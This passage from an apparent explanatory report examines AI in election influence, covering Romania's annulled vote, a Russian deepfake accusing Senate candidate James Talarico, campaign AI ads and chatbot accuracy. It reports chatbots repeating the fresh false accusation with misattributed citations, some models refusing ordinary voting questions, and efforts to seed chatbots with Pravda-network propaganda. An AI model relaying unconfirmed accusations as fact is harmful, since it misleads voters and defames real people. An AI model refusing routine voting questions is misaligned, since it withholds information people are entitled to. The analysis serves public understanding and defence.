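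Open-weight models create a larger gap in detection because anyone can download one and run it on a private computer, which leaves the developer no prompts to inspect. GoLaxy reportedly built part of its system on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. American AI companies could not have learned of that work from their own logs, and the public knows about it only because the documents leaked.

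The companies probably also catch careless operators more often than careful ones. Dark Clark's staff described their covert work, in Russian, to an American company's chatbot. Linvill said they had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught". A disciplined intelligence service would avoid this, so it could use AI often and still not appear in the reports.

The figure of 30 exposed operations does not show how common they are, because the share that OpenAI catches is unknown. If it catches half of the operations on its models, there were 60, and if it catches one in twenty, there were 600. Successful operations could be disproportionately missing from the count, because an operation works better when nobody recognises it as foreign. But an operation with a very large audience attracts journalists and researchers, so a huge undetected success seems less likely than many small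 ones.

Governments could fill some of these gaps, because intelligence agencies can see things that AI companies cannot. But US agencies now publish less of this information. The Trump administration has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they restricted free speech. The companies' reports therefore matter more than before, even though the companies choose what to investigate and publish about their own products.

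### Romania's annulled election

The most drastic official response to an online influence campaign came in Romania, where the campaign seems to have relied very little on generative AI. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few polls had shown as a serious contender, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the entire election, in which more than nine million people had voted.

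The court acted after Romania's president declassified intelligence documents about a campaign on TikTok. The documents described about 25,000 accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote, and influencers who were paid to promote Georgescu's themes. One supporter had paid TikTok users about $381,000, while Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. According to the documents, TikTok's failure to label his videos as election material also helped them spread. The intelligence agencies compared the methods to Russian operations elsewhere, but published little direct evidence that Russia had organised this one.

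None of this required an LLM. The court referred to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" but gave no example of AI-written text or AI-generated video. The published evidence concerned hidden money, coordinated accounts and TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Citing Romania as an election that generative AI overturned goes well beyond that evidence.

The Romanian investigative site Snoop later reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said that others had hijacked its campaign. Either way, some of the activity that had looked like foreign interference may have begun as advertising paid for by a domestic party.

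The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with guidance on when courts may cancel elections. It said they should do so only in exceptional circumstances, explain their reasons clearly and not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also recognised that proving online campaigning affected a result is difficult. Romania barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won it in May 2025.

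The annulment would count as a Category 6 outcome on the Breakout Scale because it was a concrete action. But the judges' decision shows how seriously they took the campaign, not how many votes it won. A court asked to annul an election because of an AI-assisted operation would face the same difficulty of proof. It could learn from a company's report which prompts the operators typed, but not how the operation affected anyone's vote.

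## The 2026 US midterm elections

Nobody could prove how many votes Romania's TikTok campaign had won, and the effect of AI on other elections is similarly hard to prove. By the end of 2024, researchers had found little evidence that AI had changed any election result that year, although many commentators had expected a flood of deepfakes. An early case had seemed to support that prediction, when phone calls using an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary.

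The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested that reassuring conclusion under different conditions. Republican campaign groups now openly used AI-generated video, and millions of voters could ask a chatbot their questions.

### Why 2024 disappointed the forecasters

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study misinformation, argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the forecasts had overlooked how hard it is to change votes. More false content does not mean people see more of it, because their attention is limited and those who want such content can already find plenty. Greater realism adds little when people accept a story mainly because it suits them. Personalised messages need good data about each voter and a way to reach them.

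In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined cases from a database compiled by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out what he typed. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that similar content would usually have been cheap to make without AI. They thought the demand for false stories mattered more than the supply.

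Wired could list only the uses that somebody had noticed, so the 78 cases don't measure how much went undetected. The argument about supply has still held up well. One of the two best-known Russian fakes of October 2026 was so crude that it could have been made years earlier. The argument that persuasion is hard looks somewhat weaker since the 2025 trials, in which chatbots moved opinions by several points, though only among people who had agreed to talk to them.

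The reviewers' point about attention applies less to chatbots, because people who ask a question want to read the answer. Two weeks before the election, chatbots repeated a false accusation from a fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas.

### The fake video of James Talarico

James Talarico, a Democrat, was running for the Senate against the Republican Ken Paxton. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on X posted a video in which a young man said that Talarico, once his teacher, had sexually assaulted him in 2012. The account used the name of a real former pupil.

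The story was false, but Talarico had taught the former pupil at the San Antonio school named in the post. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that a journalist telephoned the man the next day. He said that he was not the person in the video, that Talarico had been "a great teacher" and that nothing of the kind had happened. He called the video "very bad AI" and suspected that somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page. Detection software rated the footage more than 99% likely to be AI-generated, and visible signs included lips that did not quite match the words.

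The research company Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that specialises in fake whistleblowers. In 2024 the group had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Darren Linvill of Clemson University attributed the new video to the group partly because the accounts that shared it had also shared the group's earlier material. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes a second video from the same weeks, aimed at Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to a former intern. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

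The Talarico video had more than 850,000 views within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, before X suspended the account. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) gives more than 1.3 million for one post. Neither figure shows how many people watched, or how many of them were Texan voters. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, was inflating its view counts at the time, and some of its clips gained 200,000 views in an hour and then stopped gaining any. No published evidence shows that Storm-1516 did the same with this video, but Matryoshka's inflated counts are a good reason to distrust the raw totals. Copies of the Talarico and Brown videos were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

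### The data void

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the accusation.

A chatbot that answers questions about the news typically searches the web and summarises what it finds. Suppose it reads the ten pages that best match the question. If a voter asks when the polls close, most of those pages will come from election offices and newspapers, and one false page will do little harm. But if the voter asks about an accusation that is a few hours old, all ten may be copies of the accusation. Instructing the chatbot to prefer trustworthy sources does not help, because none has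 written about the accusation yet.

This is a data void, as Lead Stories' check shows. Its staff searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no report of the claim from an established outlet. The outlets had good reason not to report it, since editors should not print a serious accusation they cannot confirm. But their caution also left the chatbots with no reliable account to compare with the post.

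The wording of the question made the problem worse, because a post had accused Talarico and "yes" was therefore narrowly accurate but misleading. A good answer would have explained that the accusation came from an unverified video that an unknown account had posted the day before. Search engines often warn users when a subject is new and results are changing quickly, and Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, wants chatbots to do the same.

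Such a warning is better than refusing to discuss new accusations. True allegations also tend to begin with one person and no press coverage, so a chatbot that ignored every claim without an established source would protect both guilty and innocent candidates for a day or two.

Fact-checks began to fill the information void about Talarico on 21 October. They took time because somebody had to find the real former pupil, reach him by telephone and write down what he said, while the forger needed only the pupil's name and photographs and a public record of where Talarico had taught. Computing speed had little to do with the delay. Texans could already vote during those hours, and anyone who had voted could not change their ballot after reading the correction. Timing mattered here as Sanders and Schneier predicted, although one video was enough to exploit it.

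### Seeding chatbots on purpose

A propagandist might also try to create this effect deliberately. The operators of the pro-Kremlin Pravda network appear to have built it partly for this purpose. Companies might train new models on its articles, which would take months to have any effect, or a chatbot might find the articles in a web search the day they are published.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories in about a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found that the chatbots they tested repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked websites in 8%, often with a warning that the claims were disputed.

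Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard tested stories it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts presented the falsehood as fact or asked the chatbot to write it up. This is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot can fail, but it exaggerates how often ordinary users see failures. Alyukov and colleagues found that the Kremlin-linked references mostly appeared on narrow subjects with few better sources, and concluded that gaps in coverage explained them better than deliberate manipulation did. Their study was small, and both sets of tests are now old.

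The Talarico case fits their explanation. Storm-1516 posted a video of a distressed young man on a social network, which suggests that it was trying to reach people rather than language models. Brandt also thinks the group may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them. In the previous decade, search engines similarly returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that reputable outlets had neglected.

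The false answer affects a voter the same way whether or not anybody planned it, but the remedy differs. Companies should probably block the Pravda websites by name, but that would have done nothing about a new account on X.

### Why Talarico's victory does not measure the effect

Talarico won, but this shows only that the video did not cost him enough votes to lose. He might have won by more without it. He might also have gained from it, if the forgery angered voters or drew attention away from more damaging criticism.

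A generous calculation suggests that any effect was small. Suppose that the 850,000 views came from 850,000 different Texan voters, and that 1% of them switched from Talarico to Paxton. The gap between the candidates would change by

850,000 × 0.01 × 2 = 17,000 votes

because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In an electorate of ten million, that is 0.17 percentage points. Many of the real viewers must have lived elsewhere, watched more than once or already decided to vote for Paxton. The 1% is a guess, however, and an accusation of child abuse might move more people than an ordinary attack. A shift of this size would also be invisible in the result, since polls miss by far more. According to Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review by a company that tracks harmful content online, Democrats did better than the polls had suggested across the country.

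Measuring the effect would require a survey like the one that followed American Twitter users through 2016, with a record of who had seen the video and who had received the false answer from a chatbot. Some of the harm does not depend on votes. The former pupil and the intern had done nothing to enter politics, but both were named in false accusations. The intern told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up".

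### AI advertising by the campaigns

Much more of the AI-generated material in the election came from American campaigns that put their names to it than from Storm-1516, which hid its identity. The campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, which implies that the 2024 total was no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads.

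Talarico was a favourite target here too. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which he seems to look into the camera and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that he never filmed it. The video carried an "AI generated" label that Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* called "all but invisible". Later, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads that mocked him. PolitiFact describes one that shows him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary".

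Most viewers would probably take the street preacher as a caricature. The March video is more troubling because it looks like an ordinary statement to camera. Both name their sponsors, so voters know whom to blame, which they did not with the Russian video. But an ad that names its sponsor can still mislead people about what a candidate said or did. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that other ads placed Democrats beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton. A campaign could have done that with editing software in 2010, though less convincingly.

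The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, gives the best public account of how AI ads are counted. Its staff follow press reports, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and look for AI visuals in the ads they already monitor. By May they had found 33 ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By September, the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed 164, with just under $80 million spent. The project calls this an undercount because nobody can reliably tell whether an ad's makers used AI to write the script or improve the lighting.

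The method probably also affects the comparison between the parties. It is best at finding deepfakes and other conspicuous AI imagery, which Republicans evidently preferred, and it would miss a Democratic campaign that used AI to draft its scripts. The huge increase since 2024 must be partly real, but some of it may reflect how few people were looking for AI content then.

Campaigns spent most of the money on airtime and online placement. The September figures work out at nearly $490,000 per ad, far more than it costs to generate a short video. AI made the videos cheaper to produce but did not lower the price of showing them to voters. Political advertising came to more than $11 billion according to The Wrap, as quoted in Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026), so even $187 million was less than 2% of the total. It was under 3% of the lower total in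 Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), which was just over $7 billion by 29 October.

### Whether the ads swayed voters

At the end of November, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), which reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI after heavy losses up and down the ballot.

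The Republican losses are poor evidence about whether the party's AI ads worked. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but many things besides the ads could explain that result. Comparing districts with and without AI ads would also be misleading, because parties tend to spend most where a race is close or going badly. AI ads made up such a small share of spending that, if they worked exactly as well as ordinary ads, their effect would not be visible in the national result.

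Polls taken after a single ad are not much better. The Republican committee had earlier released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, during a government shutdown. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* cites an NBC News poll from a week later, in which 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed Democrats. The video did not convince most voters to blame Democrats. But nobody can say whether it reduced the share blaming Republicans, say from 54% to 52%, or had no effect, without knowing what the same voters thought beforehand or which of them had seen it.

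A randomised experiment could answer the question by showing some voters the deepfake, others a conventional ad with the same message, and a control group neither. Researchers should also test what happens when the opponent replies. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), reported that Democrats were avoiding AI ads and presenting the Republican ones as proof that the party does not care about the truth. If that reply worked, an ad that looked persuasive on its own could have lost votes overall.

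Political advertising of any kind usually has little effect, so the verdict on the AI ads is plausible, but the election did not prove it.

### What voters asked chatbots

Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites the figure in its account of a conference held days before the vote. In a country with roughly 270 million adults, that is about 22 million people, far more than any campaign could recruit to its own chatbot. The figure may also leave out people who read an AI Overview at the top of a Google search and did not think of it as using a chatbot.

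Jonathan Nagler of New York University reported that between 5% and 18% of queries in collections of conversations with Grok and ChatGPT were political. Most of these asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. Chatbots therefore have fewer opportunities to persuade, and the accuracy of their answers matters more.

Kevin Greene of Princeton tested AI models' answers to questions about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Some models refused to answer. Those that answered were generally right about 92% to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. If each of the 22 million people had asked one such question, error rates of 5% to 8% would have produced between 1.1 and 1.8 million wrong answers. Greene's questions were not a sample of what people really ask. Many errors would be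 harmless or easy to notice, but a wrong deadline could keep someone from voting.

Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on voting and election law, put hypothetical election questions to six chatbots, including Claude, Gemini and Grok. He found that they did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. This is consistent with what happened with Talarico, because fact-checkers have spent years rebutting the familiar theories about stolen elections. A chatbot can draw on hundreds of good sources for those, but it can still fail on a story that nobody has rebutted yet. Testing chatbots on old falsehoods is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave when a new one first appears.

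### Safeguards

In September, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete", which accurately describes the Talarico problem that still occurred five weeks later. Neither company answered NewsGuard's questions about it. X removed the original posts of both Russian videos, and OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian operators it caught in October. All these measures depended on a company noticing the problem first, and X acted only after the video had collected most of its views.

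No federal law governs AI in elections or requires political ads to disclose it. Several states have disclosure rules, but Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclaimers on many ads to this patchwork of rules. In the Wesleyan count, which they help direct, 69% of the AI ads, representing 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer. The true share is probably higher, because disclaimers are one way the project's staff find AI ads.

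A disclosure rule would help somewhat if the notice were large enough to read. It would tell viewers of the March video that Talarico had never spoken those words on camera, but it would have no effect on Storm-1516, which already breaks more serious rules. Outright bans face a constitutional obstacle because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including satire and much falsehood. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on those grounds.

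The federal government could have done the most to fill the data void. An official statement that a video is a Russian forgery gives newspapers something to report and chatbots something to cite. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections from attack, had publicly identified such videos in earlier years. This time it did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the two videos. Americans learned of a classified report on Russia's use of AI from two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, who described it to Politico. A statement from the agencies themselves would not have given voters who distrust Democrats such an easy reason to dismiss it.

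Besides closing the offices that tracked foreign influence, the federal government has cut its support for election officials. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that officials no longer get the training and free services that CISA used to provide. The government has also stopped supporting the network through which officials, companies and security agencies shared information about threats. States, which run American elections, had filled some of the gaps by August. But Norden doubted that new money would restore the federal role soon, because many officials would now refuse the help. They no longer trust the administration, which has itself spread false claims about elections, and many of the people they used to work with have left.

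Officials also have weak links with the AI companies. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst who spoke at the conference that Bode and Groome describe, said that poor communication left officials without access to useful tools, and that those who had access often lacked the time or skill to use them. A county clerk who sees a chatbot giving out the wrong polling place has no established way to reach someone at the company.

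### What monitors saw after the vote

Open Measures followed public posts through election day and the weeks after it. Thousands of accounts claimed that power cuts and faulty machines at polling places were deliberate attempts to stop Republicans from voting. On election night, many of the same accounts called the results statistically implausible.

The rumours lost much of their force after Trump told the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later posted doubts about voting machines, but these did not spread widely, and the monitors saw no disruptive protests. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on demand. The power cuts and machine faults were real, so nobody had to invent them. Trump's statement also seems to have done more to quiet the rumours than any detection software could have. If he had rejected the results that night, the same posts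 might have had very different consequences.

This kind of monitoring covers only public posts. It can show that a rumour is spreading, but not how many readers believe it, and a well-run AI persona would look like one more angry voter. Chatbot conversations are even harder to study from outside, because a false answer leaves no public link that others can use to find, archive and rebut it. It appears on one person's screen and may be different an hour later. NewsGuard caught the Talarico answers because it happened to ask at the right time. Google and Microsoft could check their own records to see how many voters asked the same question that day and what answer each of them got, but neither has published such a count.
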